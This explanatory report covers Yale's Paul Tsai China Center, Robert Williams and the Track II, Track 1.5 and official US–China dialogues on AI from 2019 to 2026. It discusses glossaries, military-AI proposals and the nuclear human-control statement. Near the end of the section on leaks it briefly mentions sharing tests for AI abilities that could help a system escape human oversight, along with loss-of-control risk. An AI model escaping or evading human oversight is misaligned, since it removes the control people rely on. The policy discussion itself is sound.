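# Robert D. Williams, Yale's Paul Tsai China Center and unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

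## Williams, the China Center and unofficial diplomacy before AI

Robert D. Williams, a scholar of US–China relations and Chinese law, became executive director of the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale Law School in 2015. The center researches and teaches Chinese law, works with Chinese counterparts on legal reform, and runs unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Karman Lucero, a senior fellow there who studies AI governance, has organized several such dialogues, according to a biography from Yale Center Beijing.

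AI is a hard subject for the two governments to discuss. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that in the weeks before a summit planned for September 2026, Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models and threatened sanctions, while Beijing attacked American limits on chip exports. Unofficial meetings commit neither side, so participants can raise questions that their governments are not ready to negotiate. Some of these questions are legal, such as what counts as "human control" over an autonomous weapon, so a law school with long-standing Chinese contacts can contribute.

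### How unofficial talks work

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. In one set of official US–China talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's Foreign Ministry led its side through its North America department, with support from the science ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Track II means talks between private experts, often former officials, who do not represent their governments. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials, who attend informally. Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting hear the other side directly, whereas after a Track II meeting somebody has to pass the message on to them.

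A Track II dialogue starts with conveners, often a think tank or university in each country, who need money and a place to meet. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, is a Track II on AI and national security that began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing each assembled a team of experts. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue, and the teams met quietly in neutral countries, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) describes.

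The conveners then look for delegates who know the subject and whom officials at home will listen to, which is why they often choose retired officials and officers. The Wire China described a meeting in Beijing in November 2023 between half a dozen senior retired American officers and retired Chinese officers of similar rank. The Americans included a former NATO commander in Europe and a former director of the National Security Agency. Susan Thornton, a senior fellow at the China Center, spent almost three decades at the State Department and now takes part in Track II talks, according to *U.S.-China Relations in a New Era of Competition, Interdependence, and Geopolitical Risk*, an event notice from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, APARC.

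Unofficial dialogues are generally private. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people there speak more candidly about sensitive issues and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Some groups go beyond private discussion. NPR describes the general aim as building understanding and working toward policy recommendations that both sides can accept, which eventually have to be written down. Because the talks are private, outsiders usually cannot check what was discussed or whether it changed anything.

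In the last step, participants report back to governments, which also make requests of them. The Wire China reported that before the retired officers met in Beijing, Pentagon and White House officials asked the American group to probe China's position. President Biden was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, a week later.

Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR a fuller account of how a government can use the channel. Direct talks between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran and her colleagues used Track II dialogues to float ideas about the level at which talks might resume and the topics they might cover, then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

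According to Beran, the American government used the unofficial meetings to test its ideas, then negotiated and reached the agreement through Track I. Beran is well placed to know, but she also has a stake. When she spoke to NPR, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs its own Track II discussions. It is also unclear from her account whether the military talks would have resumed without the unofficial meetings. She did not name the dialogues in which the ideas were tested, so nobody can credit the episode to Yale or any other host.

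Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes part in a Track II on economics that covers AI, and he is more cautious. He told NPR that in such talks each side learns the other's red lines and how it makes decisions. The talks can also buy time and prepare for new official contacts. But they need some support from both governments to work, and Kennedy saw a "vacuum" of leadership that they could not fill. The two sides also tend to have different concerns about AI. American officials have concentrated on cyber vulnerabilities and a possible loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials have concentrated on the stability of their political system and on making their own hardware. Brookings (2026) argues that talks are still worthwhile because its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua could explore new issues before the governments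 had fully developed their positions. Brookings is assessing its own project, but its reasoning is sound, since a delegation has more room to explore when its government has not yet settled on a position.

### From legal reform to security and technology

The China Center came to unofficial diplomacy through legal work. Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, took leave in 1997 and 1998 to serve in the Clinton administration as Special Representative for the Presidential Rule of Law Initiative. President Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, agreed at their summits in those years to cooperate on legal matters, and Gewirtz developed and led the resulting initiative. According to Sunnylands' *Professor Paul Gewirtz*, he founded the Center in 1999 as The China Law Center.

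The Center's early work consisted of joint projects between American and Chinese experts on Chinese law and policy. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, gave the Center five years of general support, which ChinaCSR described as one of the largest foundation grants any Yale Law School program had received. The foundation's president, Paul Brest, hoped that better Chinese law would help both civil liberties and business. This was also unofficial cooperation, but it was friendlier than a security dialogue because the Chinese participants wanted to reform their own institutions and the Americans had experience to share.

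By 2012 the Center was also running dialogues on matters where the two countries' interests conflicted. USCC's *Graham Webster*, a biography published by a congressional commission on China, describes Webster, a former Beijing journalist who wrote about the internet in China, as responsible from 2012 to 2017 for the Center's Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues on "a wide range of security and economic issues." CISAC's *Graham Webster*, published by Stanford University, where he went next, gives the same dates for his work on the Track II dialogues. Webster therefore had day-to-day responsibility for the dialogues during Williams's first two years as executive director. Neither biography names a successor or mentions AI among the subjects.

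In March 2016 Joseph Tsai, a Yale Law School graduate and co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, gave the Center $30 million (Welitzkin, 2016, *Yale receives $30m gift for China Center*). Yale renamed the Center after Tsai's late father, Paul Tsai, who according to the Yale Daily News was the first student from Taiwan to earn the Law School's research doctorate. By then the Center's stated purposes included improving US–China relations and American understanding of China, as well as legal reform.

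In January 2018, a partnership with Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center moved Yale's China Center closer to Washington policy. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2018) announced joint programming, research and publications meant to inform policymakers and public debate. This partnership is separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in which Brookings' partner is CISS. *The Future of US Policy Toward China* (Hass, McElveen and Williams, eds., 2020), a volume of advice for the next American administration, was the partnership's main visible product. People with posts at Yale's China Center wrote six of its chapters, on subjects including European allies, the South China Sea, crisis management, technology, data security and legal cooperation, the only one of these that would have looked familiar to the Hewlett Foundation.

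### Williams's career

Before law school, Williams taught at Shandong University in Weihai, China, and worked for the China program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. At Harvard Law School he co-founded and edited the *Harvard National Security Journal*. These details come from Coursalytics' *Robert Williams*, an undated copy of his Brookings biography. He then clerked at the Justice Department and for a federal appeals judge, and spent a year in private practice.

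Williams joined the China Center as a fellow in 2012 and became a senior fellow in 2013 and executive director in 2015, according to his CV (Brookings, *Robert D. Williams*, 2018). In 2018 he also became a nonresident fellow at Brookings and a contributing editor at *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security.

Much of his early work concerned Chinese courts and criminal justice. In December 2013 he wrote for ChinaFile on China's decision to abolish re-education through labor, a system of administrative punishment. His projects with Chinese counterparts covered the professionalism of judges, lawsuits against government agencies, food and drug safety, and alternatives to prison. According to the Coursalytics copy of his biography, his work on US–China relations "involves Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues, research, and teaching" on cybersecurity and technology governance,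 the South China Sea and regional security, and investment and trade. The biography also mentions a period as a consultant to the State Department. It does not specify which dialogues he attended or led. AI is not among the listed subjects, although "technology governance" could cover it.

It is less certain whether Williams still runs the Center. The 2020 Brookings volume, Lawfare's undated biography *Robert D. Williams* and Project Syndicate's author page *Robert Williams* all give his title as executive director, but his only article on the Project Syndicate page dates from December 2021. A January 2026 copy of Brookings' list of experts at its own China center includes Gewirtz, Thornton and another Yale senior fellow, Jamie Horsley, but not Williams, who had earlier been a nonresident senior fellow there. His absence suggests that the Brookings affiliation has ended, but it is no evidence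 either way about his Yale post, which remains unconfirmed for 2026. Both that list and Brookings' *Paul Gewirtz* give Gewirtz the separate and senior title of director.

### What Williams has argued about technology and China

Williams sets out his views on technology rivalry most fully in *Crafting a Multilateral Technology and Cybersecurity Policy* (Williams 2020). The chapter begins with what he calls an "innovation-security conundrum." Civilian companies now drive much of the innovation in technologies that armed forces also need. A government that wants to keep those technologies from a rival will be tempted to restrict the flow of data, investment and skilled people, but developing the technologies depends on those same flows. Since no country is technologically self-sufficient any longer, the United States cannot solve the problem alone.

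On this basis, Williams argued against the first Trump administration's methods, though not its complaints. He accepted that China had pressed American companies to hand over technology and had failed to keep trade commitments, and he noted the American charge that China had broken a 2015 pledge not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. But he judged that indicting Chinese hackers whom no American court would ever try had been "a spectacular failure" as a deterrent. In his view, tariffs had hurt the American economy without changing Chinese industrial policy, and export controls that allies did not share risked handicapping American firms.

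His alternative has five parts:

- Congress should pass a federal data protection law that applies to companies of every nationality, and make software and hardware producers liable for damage from known flaws they leave unpatched.
- The United States should form a digital trade agreement with like-minded countries, which would give China a long-term incentive to improve its own rules.
- Washington and its partners should impose joint sanctions on entities that take part in and profit from cybertheft, and expand operations that disrupt attacks at their source.
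- The government should return to multilateral work on how international law applies to cyberspace and autonomous weapons.
- A coordinating body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, should keep restrictions on technology narrow and consult outside experts on their likely effects.

Two of these parts are relevant to talking with China. In the part on penalties, Williams also proposed rewards. The United States could ease tariffs in return for progress against intellectual property theft. It might even stop sponsoring software that helps Chinese citizens get around internet censorship, if China gave up state-sponsored theft and its campaigns of disinformation and censorship in the American market. He added that such a deal would acknowledge Beijing's fears about the free flow of information without morally approving of them. Many defenders of internet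 freedom would still think the United States was giving up too much. The chapter also leaves a practical problem unresolved. If China did break its 2015 pledge, a new deal would need some way to check that China was complying.

The passage on international law comes closest to the later AI dialogues. Williams wanted the next administration to state openly that it shared certain interests with China: avoiding a war that a third party tricks them into, keeping cyber weapons and autonomous weapons from malicious groups outside any government's control, and understanding how the other country defines terms such as "armed conflict" and "human control" over autonomous systems. He credited this list to a 2018 article he wrote with Ben Buchanan on the US–China cybersecurity dilemma. Unofficial experts are well suited to comparing definitions, but Williams did not propose a Track II dialogue for this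 in the chapter. He named a United Nations group of governmental experts as the forum.

In *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, a working paper from a month earlier, Williams (2020) argued that American worries about Chinese technology companies were too entangled to separate into distinct national security risks. In December 2021, he and Moritz Rudolf proposed in Project Syndicate that the European Union lead an effort to calm US–China tensions, on the model of the Helsinki Process, the 1970s talks between the Western and Soviet blocs. Like the 2020 chapter, the proposal gave third countries a role in managing the rivalry.

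Williams appears to have published little on AI itself. The notes to the 2020 chapter cite ten of his own articles and papers from 2018 to 2020. They cover hacking, 5G networks, TikTok, election interference and the protection of innovation, and none has AI in its title. The chapter mentions machine learning as one of several causes of technological change, and autonomous weapons as one issue for international lawyers. It does not mention the large general-purpose models that dominate the AI dialogues of the mid-2020s.

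## The first US–China AI dialogues and what they produced, from 2019

Institutions other than Yale convened the US–China AI dialogues with the fullest public record. One is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, hold another on the digital economy, which issued recommendations on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. People with ties to Yale took part in both. Graham Webster, who was responsible for the China Center's dialogues until 2017, was a delegate to the digital economy dialogue in all three years. Ryan Hass, who edited the 2020 volume on China policy with Williams, belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua group. Webster and Hass co-wrote a Brookings commentary, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, which Webster signed as a Stanford researcher.

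There is no record of Williams taking part in either dialogue. The digital economy group publishes its delegate lists, and the American lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include neither Williams nor anyone with a China Center post. The evidence on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is weaker, because its hosts usually name only speakers and moderators. In *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tsinghua CISS named 13 of the more than 30 people who met in Bali that June, none of whom had a Yale post. Someone from Yale could have been among the rest, but there is no public evidence of it.

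### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained its origins in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. The founders feared an arms race in which each government invested in military AI because the other did, with no channel for asking what the other intended. Meserole said they began with two countries because nuclear norms had also started between two powers and then spread.

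Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the first three rounds. The South China Morning Post reported that the discussions covered subjects including off-limits targets for AI weapons. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later headed the American delegation. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026.

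Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two host institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, has taken part since the start. Sessions with officials present come close to Track 1.5, although both hosts call the dialogue Track II.

In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were especially useful. If American experts believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand the dangers, they may conclude that China will rush its systems into use and that the United States has to cut corners too. A competent Chinese memo on failure modes weakens that argument.

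Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution added scenarios, at first simple hypotheticals and later games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned from the other's choices what the other feared most.

Their best-known product is a glossary, published in August 2024. For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", the teams compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies instead of negotiating a common one, as Brookings explained in April 2024. Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms", but for at least those six, the consensus cannot have been on a shared definition. The teams still differed over how to separate autonomy from intelligence, which matters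 because any limit on autonomous weapons depends on which systems count as autonomous.

The subjects have shifted toward frontier AI. At the 2025 webinar some Chinese members doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in general, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on this. A year later, in Munich, more than 40 participants discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks and how non-state groups might misuse AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). By June 2026 the project had also produced three reports on terminology, and each side had published research of its own, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) noted in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

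### A joint text on military AI

Four members of the dialogue set out their positions in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Melanie Sisson proposes a framework, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao of CISS and Xiao each reply to it.

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. First, an AI-enabled platform malfunctions or a government uses it dangerously. The platform then acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. If that response also relies on AI-enabled weapons, it can set off another crisis.

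Governments cannot regulate every possible cause of a crisis, so they need a way to rank them. They could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios that lead to it, or start with the technologies closest to military use. Sisson does not choose between these methods and admits that all three are flawed. Nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities, some scenarios are unforeseeable, and predictions about when a technology will be ready go out of date.

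Kahl's main worry is verification. An outside observer can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and offensive cyber tools may be on both civilian and military networks. Opening the systems to inspection could expose secrets. Kahl therefore lists eight measures meant to help even without a verifiable treaty. They include a shared classification of AI incidents, notice of exercises involving drone swarms, and an exchange of testing procedures without the underlying code. A human would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two militaries. Each country would also promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

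Sun wants more technical detail and argues that a person should always approve or supervise decisions in nuclear command and the selection of lethal targets, while some surveillance and logistics systems could run without constant human control. Sun warns that human control is often "symbolic" because the person who signs off has little chance to intervene. In ranking technologies, Sun would start with those near deployment and keep watching for immature ones that suddenly advance. Sun also wants the major powers to agree on which military uses of AI to prohibit and to work toward binding rules.

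Xiao writes most about politics. The two countries are in a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. Xiao cites American export controls and investment screening, which Beijing sees as attempts to contain China, and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward".

The four agree that the United States and China have a special responsibility as the leading AI powers. Kahl's proposal for notice of exercises resembles Sun's for advance notice of deployments, and both want systematic records of how military AI fails. The contributors disagree more about what should come first. Kahl hopes that modest measures will create confidence, whereas Xiao puts trust first but accepts that technical talks on ranking risks would be a good start. Export controls are central to Xiao's account of the mistrust, but Kahl does not mention them. The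 two Chinese contributors also use "red lines" differently. Sun means forbidden military uses, while Xiao means areas too sensitive for cooperation, which Xiao thinks neither government should keep enlarging.

The text contains no joint recommendations, so an official reading it could not tell which of Kahl's eight measures the Chinese team would accept.

### The digital economy agreements

The digital economy dialogue does produce joint recommendations. Its members are former officials, academics and business people, and they negotiate a consensus agreement at each round. Three of these agreements are relevant here. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) came from a meeting in Suzhou, its *Consensus Agreement* (2024) from one in Washington, and its *Consensus Agreement* (2025) from one in Beijing.

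| Subject | December 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared language | A regularly updated English–Chinese glossary of AI terms | No proposal | Common ground on what "safety" and "security" mean |
| Channels | A Track 1.5 process with ministries and companies | Continued official AI talks, with added topics such as watermarking | Official talks on AI safety, and a separate dialogue of leading labs and experts on loss of control |
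| Testing | An agreed "AI model review" for safety, economic and social risks | Tests with the international network of AI safety institutes, which a new Chinese institute would join | Testing methods that work together, as a nearer goal than uniform standards |
| Chips | No export restrictions on AI chips on national security grounds | Possible relaxation for civilian use, with checks on the end user | Permits for uses without national security implications |
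| Limits on conduct | A code of conduct for AI companies | A ban on planting malware in each other's critical infrastructure | No cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure |

In 2023 the delegates focused mainly on companies. They proposed model review as part of a plan to let American and Chinese firms develop AI together in fields such as healthcare, but did not specify who would review the models or what would count as an unacceptable risk. By 2025 they were worried about systems approaching or exceeding human abilities and saw "some urgency" in agreeing on a framework for talks. They had also become more modest about standards. Xiao joined the Chinese delegation that year, linking it to the Brookings–Tsinghua group.

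The delegates did not claim in any of the three texts that a government had adopted an earlier recommendation, and there is little evidence in the later record that one had. In 2023 they wanted official AI talks to begin before an international summit in May 2024. The talks began in time, but Biden and Xi had already agreed to them a month before the delegates met. The Brookings–Tsinghua group published a glossary in 2024, but its terminology group was already at work by September 2023. In 2025 the delegates still hoped that Track II talks would lead to Track 1.5. As for continuing the official talks, the newsletter aisafetychina reported in 2026 that the governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years. Washington also kept restricting advanced chips.

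### The official talks in Geneva

The governments held those first official talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology officials from the White House and State Department led the American side, opposite China's Foreign Ministry, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The delegations expected different conversations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

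The mismatch is awkward for anyone who thinks unofficial dialogue prepares governments for official talks. The experts had already identified the problem in the December 2023 agreement, in which the Chinese delegates said that the most fruitful cooperation on AI would also require agreement on chip exports. That statement was public five months before Geneva, but the meeting's planners either did not know of it or could not act on it. Hass proposes that diplomats settle the agenda in advance. Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks and rule out trading chips for safety commitments. He thinks the prospects for such talks have improved because Chinese laboratories now run their own tests for extreme risks.

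### Did Track II lead to the nuclear statement?

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level."

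Shanahan had taken part in such talks since about 2020. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* described his series without naming its host. The series met in Thailand in May 2024, and no Brookings–Tsinghua round has been reported there. Its members had worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and standards for testing them. In one exercise, an algorithm failure caused a fictional country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. Participants realized that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible could document its testing and submit to a credible investigation. The American members met Pentagon officials before the Thailand round and planned to do so again afterwards, which gave their ideas a route into government.

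The strongest evidence supporting Shanahan comes from the other group. In April 2024, Brookings reported that its team and Tsinghua's shared the understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents agreed to almost exactly that in Lima seven months later. Kahl said at the 2025 webinar that the group was proud the leaders had "endorsed this principle".

But the idea was also American policy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had suggested in 2023 that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That November Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss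 the subject with Beijing. Another expert in the article said that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

Official channels were open as well. The governments held nuclear arms talks in November 2023, their first since 2019, according to GZERO Media's *To get closer, the US and China talk nukes*, though these later stalled. The Geneva meeting on AI took place six months before Lima, and aisafetychina credits it with producing the nuclear agreement, but offers no more proof than Shanahan does. Singer thought Geneva had made no meaningful progress. Sun, who had every reason to promote Track II, only listed the two official events in order in the 2026 CISS report and called Track II "an important supplementary channel".

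Shanahan's phrase "only possible" is therefore too strong. Unofficial experts on both sides had accepted the principle before the presidents did, and some of them were reporting to their governments. They may well have made it easier for Beijing to agree. But no one who negotiated the statement has publicly explained what changed China's position, and without that explanation we can't show that the statement depended on them.

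The statement is also narrow and, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin*, nonbinding. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning, communications and other parts of the nuclear system. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

### Expertise and leaks

Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in Track II talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals. They argued that scientists and company experts would bring practical knowledge of safety tests and draw the discussion away from geopolitics. Sun works in the field he was criticizing, which makes the complaint more credible.

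Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at the American AI company Anthropic, gave keynote speeches at two sessions of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in Bali later the same month. However, the Chinese keynote speaker at the session on the prospects of AI companies was a scholar at a policy institute. By contrast, the American delegations to the digital economy dialogue included investors, consultants and an insurance executive, but nobody from a company building frontier AI models. In 2025 they proposed a dialogue on loss of control among leading labs, which would bring in such companies.

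Bringing in such people also increases the risk of leaking sensitive information. In *Topics for Track IIs*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned that participants could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal how capable their country's systems are. An engineer from a leading lab has many more such secrets to give away than a retired diplomat does.

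One former American official in Shanahan's series told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was probably collecting information on the Americans. The official welcomed this because an intelligence report would carry their message to Beijing faster. That is a fair point about messages the Americans want to send, but it doesn't address information they might reveal by accident.

IAPS's own answer is to choose topics carefully. It thinks the two sides can safely compare regulations, discuss how catastrophic accidents might happen and propose limits on AI development. Singer would let them compare how they organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts used to extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge. IAPS is more permissive about one kind of technical detail and would let experts share how they test for abilities that could help an AI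 system escape human oversight.

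## The China Center's own AI dialogues, to late 2026

The best evidence that the China Center runs AI dialogues is one sentence in Karman Lucero's biography. According to the version Yale Center Beijing posted for a May 2026 event, Lucero has organized "multiple ongoing track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues" on AI governance within and between countries. Academics, private-sector experts and policymakers from the United States and China take part.

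The biography gives no Chinese partner, start date, funder or published text for any of the dialogues. An earlier, undated biography, Lawfare's *Karman Lucero*, does not mention AI dialogues, although Lucero had by then studied AI's effects on law at the Data & Society Research Institute and worked on AI policy for Microsoft. Neither biography mentions Williams, and there is no public evidence that he organized or attended these dialogues.

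Lucero told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the US and China need three kinds of channel: an official one, exchanges between academics and ordinary people, and discussions among other experts (Wang 2025, *AI devt in China, the US should be two galaxies*). He said AI is "too big for just government actors to decide everything."

Yale and Renmin University in Beijing held two rounds of dialogue on AI and US–China relations in April 2023, according to PublicNow's *Renmin University of China and Yale University Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Yale co-chair was Ted Wittenstein, who runs an AI program at the university's Jackson School of Global Affairs. This series is separate from the China Center's but easy to mistake for it. Lucero has been a visiting scholar at Renmin, and Williams began lecturing at Jackson in 2016, according to the CV published by Brookings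 (2018).

### A visit, two public events and a lecture

The Center's exchanges in China in the first half of 2026 are better documented. On March 16 Lucero led a delegation on a visit to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which is separate from CISS. According to the institute's own account, I-AIIG (2026), its vice dean, Liang Zheng, received the Americans with Chen Tianhao, who teaches public policy at Tsinghua, and Tang Xinhua, who researches international relations there. They discussed academic collaboration on AI governance, how to organize international dialogue, and the obstacles to scientific exchange. The institute did not announce a joint dialogue, though two institutions planning one might well discuss these topics.

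In May the Center's scholars spoke at two public events at Yale Center Beijing, in a series comparing American and Chinese AI law. On May 18 Lucero and Han Wu, a partner at the law firm King & Wood, were to take real disputes over training data, deepfakes and misinformation and ask how the other country's courts might have handled them. On May 26 Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow who founded the website China Law Translate, and the Beijing lawyer Wenjuan Zhang were to discuss who is liable when AI causes harm. Their examples ranged from self-driving cars to psychosis, with particular attention to children.

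Lucero gave a lecture at Nanchang University on June 17 to more than 30 teachers and students. According to Nanchang University Law School's *Yale Law School Paul Tsai China Center Senior Fellow Karman Lucero Visits* (2026), his approach was to ask whether each institution has the authority and capacity to govern AI. The audience asked about training data and about liability for "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems present as fact.

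None of these four occasions was a Track II dialogue. They show that the public work of the Center's staff is nearly all on domestic law.

### Deepfakes and what a government can promise

Domestic law limits what a government can promise in diplomacy, for example about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Suppose a faked video of a political leader spreads in both countries during a crisis, and the two governments want to promise each other to get such videos taken down.

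Beijing could probably keep the promise, since China's internet regulator has issued binding rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content, as Lucero (2024) explained in *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. Washington might not be able to, partly because American regulators mostly work sector by sector. Lucero also cited two 2024 Supreme Court decisions, *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Moody v. NetChoice*, to support the idea that the Constitution protects a platform's moderation algorithms as speech. *Moody* is the better support, since in *Murthy* the Court held only that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent, but it would not cover most faked speeches. A president who signed the promise could therefore break it unintentionally,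 and Chinese officials might see that as bad faith.

The two governments would also disagree about what to remove. The Chinese regulator requires language models' output to conform to "socialist values" and to Communist Party positions on sensitive topics, so a joint promise to fight "AI disinformation" could commit the United States to helping suppress political criticism. Lucero advises Washington not to try to harmonize its misinformation policies with China's.

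This kind of analysis helps with proposals from outside the legal field. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) suggested that the governments make their watermarking technologies compatible, coordinate their responses to deepfakes and disinformation, and cooperate against AI-enabled fraud. Fraud is a crime in both countries, and a watermark can show that a video is machine-made without anyone judging its politics. Coordinated responses to disinformation would raise both legal problems above, so a negotiator would do better to leave them out at first.

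Lucero applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. No president will approve every use of a drone, so besides agreeing on principles, each side has to understand how the other's armed forces would apply them. Lucero thinks Track II talks are a good place to work through those details.

### Is there a link to military AI or catastrophic risk?

No available account ties Yale's own meetings to military AI or catastrophic risk. Lucero has discussed both subjects, but he was giving his own opinions, not describing any meeting's agenda. His 2024 essay mentions autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear launches. In *Interview with Karman Lucero*, published by a Fudan University research center, he told Xiao Zehui (2025) that risks from biosecurity to nuclear command had led to some shared declarations, but that countries found it far easier to list such concerns than to act on them.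 The phrase "transnational AI governance" in his biography could include weapons, or it could mean copyright and data protection.

Samm Sacks joined Track II talks in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that she hears in such talks "a sense of shared vulnerability" created by AI, and she wants the two governments to signal that they must deal with AI safety, hacking and biological risks together. If Yale had hosted those talks, they would be some evidence of an interest in catastrophic risk.

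But Sacks did not name the hosts. NPR gave her affiliations as Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America. She had still been a senior fellow at the China Center when she attended the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2025), a cultural exchange. Her biography in that program mentions frequent Track II talks on AI and data, also without naming the hosts.

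Crediting Yale with the talks Sacks described would be a guess, because many other organizations could have hosted them. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The Asia Society took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on August 25 with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

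### The government talks of 2026

Meanwhile, the two governments began talking about AI again. In the Fudan interview, Lucero had thought this possible but added that "we are not there yet." After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that they had discussed guardrails but that these were hard to set up between competitors, as Geopolitechs reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

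The most likely reason for the change is alarm about a new model, Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggested that the model's hacking ability had frightened American officials into talking to China, and Bessent mentioned Mythos when he announced the plan. Unofficial dialogues may have given officials ideas about what to discuss, but neither Trump nor Bessent cited those dialogues as a reason to start talks.

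Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. They did not, and in early September Xiao Qian was still urging both governments to move quickly. The two governments discussed AI on September 20 in New York, during trade talks between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) has only one sentence about the AI discussion.

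Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that Xi's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own account of what they had settled. Both announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

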